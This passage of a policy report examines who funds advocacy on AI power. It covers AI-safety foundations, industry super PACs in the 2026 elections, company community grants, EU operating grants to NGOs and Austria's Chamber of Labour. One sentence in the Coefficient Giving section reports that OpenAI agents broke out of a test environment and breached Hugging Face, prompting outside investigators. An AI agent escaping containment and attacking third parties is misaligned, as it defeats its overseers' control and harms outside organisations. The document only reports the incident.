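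Humanity AI's open call is much closer to organized representation. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications from September 10 to October 21, 2026, for projects in which the affected people set the goals. Examples in its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) include workers organizing for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace and a coalition challenging AI surveillance there. The rules exclude research-only projects and those that mainly teach people to use AI tools.

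Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years, so $10 million could pay for ten projects at the maximum or more than 130 at the minimum. Some of the money will go to technical work, such as building datasets and auditing AI systems. The lead applicant must be a 501(c)(3) charity, so a union would have to apply through a charity or join someone else's project. Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any grantees by early December.

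The $10 million would be a small sum even if organizers won all of it. The OpenAI Foundation reported in *Supporting Communities* (2026) that it gave five times as much to 163 community nonprofits in October 2026. American unions could spend 16 times as much every year by putting 1% of their estimated dues toward work on AI.

### Coefficient Giving and the AI safety groups

The other main group of foundations and nonprofits grew out of concern that advanced AI could escape human control. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient expects to give $2 billion in 2026, half to global health charities.

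No AI developer controls Coefficient, but its money has links to AI. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops AI, so any part of the fortune still in Meta shares is tied to AI. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told the news site Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive people. The grant was more than four times the total of Humanity AI's first round, and it helped build expertise that companies now use. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two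 researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Berger defends this arrangement by arguing that governments move too slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He has a point, since no public agency was ready to do the work. TNW objects that the budget for checking AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies, because their shareholders will give much of the next wave of donations. The Garland Fund's grantee lost about 70% of a promised grant when the market fell, which shows how quickly such dependence can do harm.

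The Future of Life Institute, best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause, is less dependent on AI wealth. Most of its money came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave it in 2021. The gift was worth more than $600 million at the time. However, Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large investment round that same year.

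The institute also helps run the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organizations on four continents. The coalition plans to coordinate work on AI policy and develop messages that "move people from concern to action". Olson's theory predicts this gap between widespread worry and a lack of organization. But the coalition's members are organizations, many of them research institutes and policy groups, so it is not a body that ordinary people can join and vote in.

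It is unclear how much each backer contributes to the coalition. One co-founder, Frank McCourt, who made his fortune in real estate and sports, leads Project Liberty, which sits on the steering committee. The Omidyar Network sits on the committee too and also belongs to Humanity AI, so the two clusters of funders overlap. This could help advocates who need money for both safety and economic issues.

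Donors close to the AI safety movement also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Its past funders include Coefficient, under its former name, and the Future of Life Institute. Reporters can expose what companies are doing, and a well-informed public may be easier to organize. But a newsroom can't bargain with an employer or lobby for a bill. A funder that chooses which subjects get covered also has some of the power that Francis attributes to the Garland Fund.

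### Grantees that have criticized Anthropic

Two events in November 2026 suggest that foundations with ties to AI wealth haven't made all their grantees too timid to embarrass the companies involved.

METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The finding was unwelcome because evidence of faster progress strengthens the case for restrictions. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models.

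The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns on the dangers of AI, went further. It organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that Anthropic itself warned about. Coefficient, under its former name, had given the center several million dollars in 2022 and 2023. That money came from an early Anthropic investor, whose stake could have lost value if the statement had put off buyers as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

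These are good counterexamples to the claim that shared funders silence their grantees, but there are only two, and they attracted attention because they were critical. Nobody can easily count the reports an evaluator softened or the campaigns a nonprofit never proposed. Old grants may also have little influence on a group that has since found other donors.

METR also depends on the companies it evaluates. In a separate assessment that month, it used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An evaluator with ideal donors would have had the same problem, because the company would still decide what it could see and publish.

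Both criticisms were also about a single company's safety and pace, which its rivals have little reason to defend. They show that METR and the Center for AI Safety will criticize a leading developer, but not that donors with AI wealth would pay for a campaign to move income or power from AI owners to everyone else.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such groups have the wrong structure, however well they behave. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 organizations that wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, as resident inspectors do in nuclear plants. The forum said these evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman traced the money and careers behind the forum's members and doubted that those members were independent.

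Bak-Coleman found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund many of the evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs a forum member called Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Bak-Coleman exempts a few forum members, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Humanity AI also supports.

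Bak-Coleman applies the standard in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He invites readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity with oil money paid their inspectors. Most people would probably trust those inspectors less.

He expects the evaluators' defenders to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Selling is the better answer because it removes the financial conflict, though friendships and habits of thought remain. A donor who moves shares into a charitable vehicle gives up the personal profit, but the amount available for grants still rises and falls with the company's value, so even a selfless donor keeps some of the conflict.

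Bak-Coleman answers that individual cases miss the point, because the public has to be able to trust the structure. That is a reasonable demand of an inspector. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its cases without anyone having to prove bias. But Bak-Coleman's evidence consists of relationships, with no example of an evaluation that a funder changed. He also warns that his map of connections, made with a lot of help from AI, may contain errors. A rule against any past link with the industry would also exclude many of the people who understand the technology best.

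His objection is less damaging for advocacy than for inspection, because an advocate doesn't have to be neutral. The Center for AI Safety's statement could be useful whatever its funders' motives were. But advocates do need a patron that cannot withdraw, and Humanity AI's commitment runs for only five years and its open-call grants for at most three. A foundation could solve this by giving an advocacy group an irrevocable endowment, preferably invested outside AI. However, few foundations like to give up that much control. The Garland Fund began with a promise not to interfere and kept that promise for only seven years.

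## AI developers and their investors: the record of what they sponsor

The owners of AI companies have a financial reason to oppose reforms that would cut AI profits. But they are some of the biggest new donors in American public life, and they disagree about which laws they want. Some have paid to defeat politicians who propose rules for AI, while others have paid to elect them. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, have also offered money and other help to community groups, most of which have little to do with AI policy.

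### Two rival election networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, backs candidates who favor light regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million but have given only half. The network claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

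Its main opponent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) whose affiliated super PACs back candidates who want stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That included $20 million from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million in July, so the company has probably supplied a little under 40% of the group's money. Public First Action does not publish its donors' names, but Carson told CNBC that they included employees of OpenAI and Google.

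These totals are higher than what either side could spend on candidates. In April, Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million but had disclosed only $50 million in donations to its super PACs. The $125 million probably included pledges, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million, and money for nonprofit arms, which cannot legally work mainly on elections.

Early in 2026, Meta planned to spend about $65 million through its own political committees, mostly on state races. Because states have passed most of the country's AI laws so far, that money could matter as much as the better-known spending on Congress.

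### The Manhattan primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a seat so safe for Democrats that the primary would effectively decide the winner.

Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores. The three AI-focused committees on his side spent nearly $19 million, including $13.2 million from Public First's Democratic super PAC, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote.

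Neither side got quite what it wanted. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher told the two companies in his victory speech he would not take his cues from either of them. It is hard to know whether the AI money changed the result, since Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

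Leading the Future's choice of target is more informative than the result. Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the weakened law but spent $8 million against a politician who had wanted a stronger one.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future wanted them to know that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First that it would support those who did. If he is right, the money could influence legislators who never face a hostile advertisement.

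The threat also prompted donations to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began giving to candidates because he feared that a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group would silence them (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

### What happened in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official filings that the two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million of that in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

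Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most the industry spent on any competitive race in the November election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

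Both networks still did well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won and only one had lost, while Public First's only defeat was Bores. But a donor who mostly backs likely winners will have a good record even if the money changes nothing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI super PACs. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

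White sees the November results as a defeat for both industries, which is true of the money they spent in competitive races. But the defeats are weak evidence of a backlash against AI donors, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere. Hashim (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026) calls the result the Democrats' best since Watergate by some measures, and doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks (*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 2026) cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named corruption or the cost of living.

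Voters were much clearer when the question was about AI itself, rejecting data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This suggests that the industry has trouble using money to make an unpopular technology popular. In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Advocates should not take too much comfort from this. Hashim expects the new Congress to be much more likely to pass a strong AI law, and the companies will have many chances to influence its details. Few voters follow disputes over reporting deadlines or the size of fines, so money may be more effective there than in a Senate race.

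### What each side asks of the law

The networks disagree most about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI. NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act.

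Public First Action has fought attempts at preemption, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Both groups also want protections for children online. Their positions are therefore closer than their spending suggests, and a federal law with moderately strong safety rules might give both much of what they have asked for.

When Anthropic made the first gift in February, it listed four priorities it hoped the money would promote (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted developers to be more open about how they manage risks, opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, and supported export controls on AI chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

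In July, Anthropic (2026) went further, calling for independent evaluation of models that pose catastrophic risks, civil penalties for unsafe practices and a way for governments to "slow or block" the release of a dangerous model. These would be real constraints on a developer, and the last could cost Anthropic a great deal if a government used it against one of the company's models.

### The terms of Anthropic's $40 million

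Both of Anthropic's gifts are for public education and policy work, which for a 501(c)(4) can include lobbying. Neither can be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. The $40 million is more relevant to organized representation than most election money, because an organization that lobbies every year can outlast a campaign.

The restriction was not public at first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the February gift as money for candidates, and many other outlets made the same assumption. Anthropic's announcement was vague on the point, and neither the company nor Public First Action corrected the reports.

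Anthropic disclosed the restriction in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the confusion probably helped Public First. Politicians and other donors thought a rich company was backing its campaigns, so it got some of the benefit of that reputation without having the money to spend.

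In this confirmed case, Anthropic left the public with a false impression of what its gift to a nonprofit could pay for, though there is no proof that it meant to. The company did announce the gift, and the restriction made the company's political role smaller than people believed. But the case shows how hard it is to judge a sponsor when only the sponsor and the recipient know the terms.

In practice, education is hard to separate from electioneering. Public First Action ran advertisements telling voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him about AI safeguards. Such an advertisement can help a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Anthropic's money can also free up other donations for campaigns, if Public First Action would otherwise have spent those donations on education.

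Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Employees who disagree with their bosses

People who work for AI companies have also begun giving their own money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's main super PAC in May 2026. By the end of June, he and five colleagues had given Public First's super PACs $3.15 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. That was about a quarter of the $12.9 million the super PACs had disclosed. Unlike the company's own gifts, this money can pay for campaigns.

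Their donations are broadly in line with their employer's position, but those of some OpenAI employees are not. Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October, and that the donors included an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. The total also included spending by Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million.

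OpenAI's staff also seem to have influenced the donations of its president, Greg Brockman. Around the end of September, he told them he had no plans to make the second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from employees, whose internal messages Lovely obtained. Bad publicity may also have contributed.

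Jedlička predicted that people whose living depends on AI would side with the industry's owners. These employees are at least a partial exception, and an important one, because they cost a pro-industry group $25 million without spending anything. But like other workers, they could lose influence if AI takes over much of their work.

### The OpenAI Foundation's community grants

Far more organizations have received community grants than election money. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, committed $50 million to the first round of its People-First AI Fund in 2025, and 208 nonprofits shared $40.5 million of that in December. In October 2026 the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits through the fund, an average of about $307,000 each.

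The OpenAI Foundation's grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. A recipient could spend some of the money on lobbying, within the usual legal limits for charities, even for rules that OpenAI dislikes.

Few recipients are likely to do so, because the foundation chose them for other work. The 2026 round's priorities were support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. The Nashville Jazz Workshop, for example, plans to make its concert archive searchable. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which provides free legal help to poor residents of a California county, is testing AI tools for taking on new clients and producing material in several languages.

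JustFix may come closest to organized representation. It is a New York group that helps renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction, and renters and organizers are helping to design its AI tools. The tools could give tenants more power against their landlords but would not give anyone more power against an AI company.

If each of the 163 recipients spent a tenth of its grant on lobbying, the total would be $5 million, about what Leading the Future's committees spent on one losing Senate candidate. Most of that lobbying would probably be about housing, arts budgets and other local concerns. Humanity AI's open call is much smaller, but it could do more to limit AI companies' power because it invites workers to organize.

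### Money for newsrooms

OpenAI had paid for journalism before the foundation's grants. In 2023 the company gave the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms, $5 million and offered up to $5 million more in credits for its technology. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft each put up $2.5 million in cash and the same amount in credits for AI projects at several city newspapers.

Recipients in the foundation's 2026 round also include the American Journalism Project; the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 local news organizations; and Honolulu Civil Beat, which uses AI to make Hawaii's legislative records easier to search. Civil Beat's project could help anyone who wants to influence a state law, including opponents of the AI industry.

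Journalism is sensitive for a developer to fund because reporters are often the ones who discover what a company has done. Unrestricted grants are much safer than credits, because a newsroom that builds its archive around one company's technology may find it expensive to switch. But even a newsroom with an unconditional grant may hope for another, and the foundation chose a new group of mostly different recipients within a year.

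### Claude Corps and research on work

Anthropic's largest community program is Claude Corps, a $150 million initiative to provide nonprofits with fellows trained in AI, along with grants and AI tools. That is nearly four times what the company has given to Public First Action.

In *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, Varela asked in August whether companies' offers of free AI tools and expert staff were too good to be true. She observed that few groups need such help more than nonprofits, which face rising demand after funding cuts and the end of the US foreign aid agency, USAID. A charity in that position will find it hard to refuse, whatever it thinks of the company making the offer.

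Donated staff and software raise a different problem from cash. If a fellow automates a food bank's scheduling, the food bank saves money that it can spend as it likes, perhaps on advocacy. But once the fellow leaves, the food bank may need to keep paying for the technology, and it may have lost the employees who knew how to do the scheduling without it. That dependence gives the sponsor some influence even if it never asks for anything.

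Anthropic also runs an Economic Futures Research Fund, which supports research on how AI affects the economy and work. A union could use the findings in negotiations, and a legislator could use them to justify a tax. But research funding can favor some questions over others. An economist might more easily get money to study which jobs are changing than to study how workers could stop the changes.

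The largest sums differ considerably in what they allow:

| Source | Recipient or program | Amount | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Leading the Future | $75 million | Electing candidates who favor light regulation |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Education and policy work, but no influence on candidates' elections |
| OpenAI Foundation | People-First AI Fund, 2026 round | $50 million | Unrestricted grants for services, arts and local journalism |
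| Anthropic | Claude Corps | $150 million | Fellows, grants and AI tools for nonprofits |

None of these programs is for bargaining between workers and employers. The best-known payments from AI developers to a union fund training at the teachers' academy.

### Google, New America and Open Markets

The most famous case of a critic leaving an institution funded by a technology company predates the current AI industry. New America, a research institute in Washington, had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt, and his family's foundation. It also housed Open Markets, a team of about ten people who studied monopolies and often criticized Google.

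In June 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who led Open Markets, published a statement on New America's website that praised the fine and urged American regulators to act. According to The New York Times, Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy with it. The statement disappeared from the website for a few hours. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that his team would have to leave, and the team had left by the end of August.

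Slaughter denied that Google was responsible, and Google said it had played no part in the decision. Slaughter said that Lynn had repeatedly failed to be open with colleagues, and she told him in a message that the decision had nothing to do with the content of his work. But in the same message she accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole", which is hard to explain unless his conduct put the institute's funding or relationships at risk.

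Both accounts could be partly true. Google would not have needed to demand anything if New America's leaders already worried about how a major donor would react. The correlation between gifts and comments in *Hall of Mirrors* could arise the same way, without an explicit bargain.

The case is also evidence that rival donors can keep a critic going. After losing its host, Open Markets became an independent institute, raised money elsewhere and went on criticizing Google. In 2021 Lina Khan, who had worked on the team, became head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main US antitrust agencies. A less prominent team might have found no one to replace the money.

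### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

A developer can also pressure groups that it doesn't fund. In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Several had opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI asked some of the nonprofits for information about their donors.

Encode, a small group that had campaigned for an AI transparency law in California, said OpenAI had also demanded its private communications about the bill. OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating with its critics. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

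OpenAI's question about whether a competitor was paying for attacks on it was reasonable, and it will remain so as long as AI companies are rivals. But a document request that takes little effort for a large company can take up weeks of a small nonprofit's time. Groups that depend on one developer's rivals may therefore need money for lawyers as well as advocacy.

### How far rivalry protects dissent

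Defenders of taking AI companies' money can rightly point to two protections, unrestricted grants and the number of competing donors. The American Federation of Teachers accepted money from three AI companies and still called for taxes on the industry. Bores had nearly $19 million in support after Leading the Future began opposing him, so a politician who angers one group of AI investors may still have other backers.

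But the protection doesn't extend to reforms that would cost all the rivals money. If a group lost one developer's support because it proposed a tax on automated work, it could not count on another developer to replace that support. It would probably have to turn to unions or to foundations with little AI-linked wealth.

Critics also doubt that Public First's backers are as public-spirited as they appear. White, who runs the tracker of the network's spending, told NPR that its fight with Leading the Future "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). On this view, Anthropic supports rules that suit its business.

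Anthropic denies this. It argues that effective regulation would increase scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller competitors. The second point is a good answer to the common complaint that large companies use regulation to keep small ones out.

Other parts of Anthropic's program fit the criticism better. Its proposals for export controls on chips and curbs on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, would slow its Chinese competitors. Anthropic justifies both on national security grounds, and they may be good policy, but they also protect its lead. Transparency rules would also cost less for a developer that already tests its models carefully and publishes the results than for a less careful rival.

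A self-interested company can still support good rules, and advocates of safety laws would be foolish to refuse its help because it might profit. The alliance's narrow scope is a more serious limitation, since a company could meet every safety standard on Anthropic's list and still sell systems that replace most workers. Anthropic's February announcement mentioned job growth as part of good AI policy, but none of the four priorities it gave for its donation concerned jobs, wages or workers' rights.

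Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. This proposal is the main overlap between safety and human influence, because it would let a government overrule a developer. But gradual disempowerment could happen through thousands of ordinary products, none of them dangerous enough for a regulator to block.

A developer could sponsor organized representation through existing kinds of grants. The OpenAI Foundation already gives money without telling recipients how to spend it, and Anthropic has given money that can pay for lobbying. Either could give money on the same terms, preferably as an endowment, to a membership organization that bargains over automation.

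## Governments: public grants, compulsory levies and conflicts of interest

Unlike the other candidate sponsors, governments can prevent free riding by making everyone contribute through taxes. They can spend tax revenue on grants to advocacy groups, as the European Union does. They can also create a representative body by law and give it its own compulsory levy, as Austria has done for employees. The choice between these models matters most when the recipients oppose something the government wants.

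### How the EU pays groups that lobby it

Most EU money for nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) pays for particular projects. Operating grants help with a group's general running costs, such as rent and salaries. The European Court of Auditors' *Transparency of EU funding granted to NGOs* (2025) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, committed €4.8 billion to NGOs under the EU's internal policies from 2021 to 2023, of which only about €0.3 billion was for operating grants.

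The current dispute began with an even smaller sum, the €15.6 million a year in operating grants that LIFE, the EU's environment and climate program, gives environmental groups. Each group can receive at most €700,000. Both figures come from *NGO funding & transparency* (2025) by the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of such groups.

A group that applies for a grant writes a work program describing what it will do with the money. If it wins, the program becomes part of the contract, and the group must carry it out. A group that proposed to meet members of the European Parliament (MEPs) about a pesticide law would therefore have a contractual duty to meet them. Critics could then correctly say that the Commission was paying people to lobby Parliament, although the group could also correctly say that the lobbying was its own idea.

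In a January 2025 debate (European Parliament, 2025), the EU's budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, admitted it was "inappropriate" for Commission departments to make agreements obliging NGOs to lobby MEPs. He later explained in a written reply to an MEP, *Answer given by Mr Serafin on behalf of the European Commission*, that NGOs propose their own programs and that the Commission does not impose advocacy on them.

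By then the Commission had issued guidance, dated May 2024, that grant agreements should not require lobbying. The EEB says that groups received it only in November, when most had nearly finished the year's work. The Good Lobby's *The end of NGO advocacy in Europe* (2025) interprets the guidance to mean that LIFE money could no longer pay for any advocacy, but the EEB maintains that it changed nothing in practice, because the Commission had never told anyone to lobby.

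The Commission's next statement, on April 1, 2025, came just after an objection in Parliament to LIFE's funding of NGOs had failed by one vote. The statement was closer to The Good Lobby's reading and acknowledged "undue lobbying activities" in some work programs, as Euronews reported in *Commission denies singling out NGOs in green funding row* (2025). NGOs could no longer use the grants to target "specific policies or MEPs", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confirms existence of inappropriate lobbying activities through LIFE programme*. If the Commission enforces it strictly, this restriction is severe, because it is hard to influence a law without targeting a specific policy.

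### Parliament's investigation

In June 2025 the European Parliament set up a working group to examine NGO funding. The center-right European People's Party (EPP) proposed it and two groups further to the right supported it, according to Philea's *European Parliament creates official working group to scrutinise NGO funding* (2025). Socialists, liberals, Greens and the Left boycotted it. One opponent, Vlad Vasile-Voiculescu, had wanted it to examine every kind of organization that receives EU money and to involve the auditors (Agence Europe, *First meeting of European Parliament working group on NGO funding*).

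The working group examined 119 contracts and flagged 63 for "reputational risk". The money under examination came to €41 million, according to *Fondi Ue alle Ong, 41 milioni sotto esame* (Caccioppoli, 2026). On November 24, 2026, the group adopted its report by seven votes to five. It had found no concrete proof that the Commission paid NGOs to lobby on its behalf, and no breach of EU law, according to *Last week, the EPP did it again* (Giufrè, 2026). Dirk Gotink, one of the report's two authors, had said in February that the aim was to find out whether the funding was "politically" undesirable rather than illegal.

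Accounts of the recommendations differ. Giufrè, who writes for The Good Lobby, describes a ban on using EU funds for lobbying and advocacy, with at least five years' exclusion from EU funding for proven breaches. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, read the draft as proposing to end operating grants for civil society groups altogether. Ending the grants would be much worse for the groups, since a ban on lobbying with EU money would still let them spend it on rent and research. Neither proposal is law, and the report will not go to a vote of the full Parliament. It is meant to influence negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which national leaders will discuss on December 17 and 18.

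*No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers' expense* (2026), the EPP's response to the report, raises a reasonable objection. An executive that funds only groups it likes could use them to pressure the legislature. The auditors also found that one LIFE grant included meetings with MEPs that the public database did not disclose. Publishing the full work programs would fix the disclosure problem without taking away the money.

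A ban for NGOs alone would also be uneven. *Setting the record straight* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025) points out that most of the auditors' criticisms could apply equally to companies and consultancies that receive EU funds. The largest companies and business associations on the EU's lobbying register spent €382 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Defunding* (Katzemich, 2026). That is about 24 times LIFE's operating grants. The comparison is rough because the €382 million covers lobbying on every subject, while the grants pay for much besides lobbying and are not the NGOs' only income.

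### Opposing the funder's AI policy

At least one group that has received EU funding has opposed the European Commission on AI policy. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, got 35.2% of its €6.8 million income in 2024 from an EU operating grant, according to its *Financial Information*. In December 2025, it wrote to EU governments about the Commission's plan to loosen digital rules and asked them to "decisively oppose" further deregulation (Agence Europe, *BEUC urges Member States not to back European Commission’s digital simplification package*). The plan included delaying parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. BEUC's opposition is consistent with the American studies in which public money generally did not silence nonprofits.

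If BEUC could not use its grant for such a letter, it would still have about €4.4 million from other sources. Many groups would have much less. The auditors could trace the funding of 51 organizations in their sample, and more than 85% of those got most of their money from public sources. For half, the EU budget was the largest source. If a new group opposing AI-driven disempowerment relied on the EU to that extent, a ban on lobbying with grant money would leave it able to study the problem but hardly able to campaign.

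A funder can also end a grant without banning anything. This year the EU declined to renew operating grants for networks working on social rights, racism and volunteering, and it removed such grants in public health, according to Civil Society Europe's *Statement on EU Funding Gaps for Civil Society Organisations* (2026). There is no evidence that these networks lost funding because of their opinions. But a group that doesn't know why others lost their grants may become more careful not to risk its own.

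The Commission has meanwhile given civil society a more formal forum, the new Civil Society Platform. Its 30 selected members first met in November 2026, according to Civil Society Europe's newsletter (2026), but membership doesn't guarantee an operating grant.

### Austria's Chamber of Labour

Austria gives employees a representative body that does not have to apply for grants. The Chamber of Labour (Arbeiterkammer) dates from 1920 and has about four million members in a country of nine million people. The law requires most employees to be members. The main exceptions are senior managers, many civil servants and most farm workers. People who lose their jobs can remain members without paying.

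Members pay 0.5% of their gross monthly wage, up to the ceiling for social insurance contributions. That ceiling is €6,930 a month in 2026, so the most anyone pays is about €35 a month. Employers deduct the levy along with social insurance, and the health insurance fund passes it on to the chamber. At recent wages it raises roughly €600 million a year, several times what the ten foundations behind Humanity AI have promised to spend annually.

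Every five years, members elect an assembly for each of the nine provincial chambers. They vote for lists of candidates, and most lists come from the trade union wings of political parties. Social Democratic trade unionists won a majority of the national vote in 2024. Turnout is usually below half, which weakens the chamber's claim to speak for all its members, but members can at least vote its leaders out.

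In return for the levy, members get free advice on employment, tax and consumer problems, and the chamber can represent them in court against an employer. It handles about two million inquiries a year. It works closely with the unions and leaves wage bargaining to them.

The chamber also has a formal role in lawmaking. Ministries send it draft laws for comment, and it employs economists and lawyers who can respond in detail. This resembles Olson's by-product lobbying, except that the law requires membership. Austrians have largely accepted this requirement. When the chamber asked its members in 1996 whether to keep it, about nine in ten of those who voted said yes.

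The chamber has already used its money to question a government's use of AI. Austria's public employment service planned to use an algorithm to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The Upper Austrian chamber paid for a critical study of the algorithm by researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, published in 2020. A group that depended on the employment ministry for an annual grant might have hesitated to commission it.

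Politicians can still threaten the chamber's income. The right-wing Freedom Party and the liberal NEOS have long opposed compulsory membership. After the Freedom Party entered government in 2017, the coalition pressed Austria's chambers to reduce the burden on their members, and the Chamber of Labour responded by offering more services instead of a lower levy. In November 2025, the president of the Economic Chamber, which represents businesses, resigned over a pay dispute that also revived the argument about compulsory chambers in general.

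Since 2008 the constitution has recognized self-governing bodies of this kind, which probably makes the chamber hard to abolish. But the 0.5% maximum is set by an ordinary law, so a simple majority in parliament could lower it. The chamber is therefore safer than a grantee that must reapply every few years, though a hostile government could still cut its budget severely.

### What happens to the levy if wages shrink

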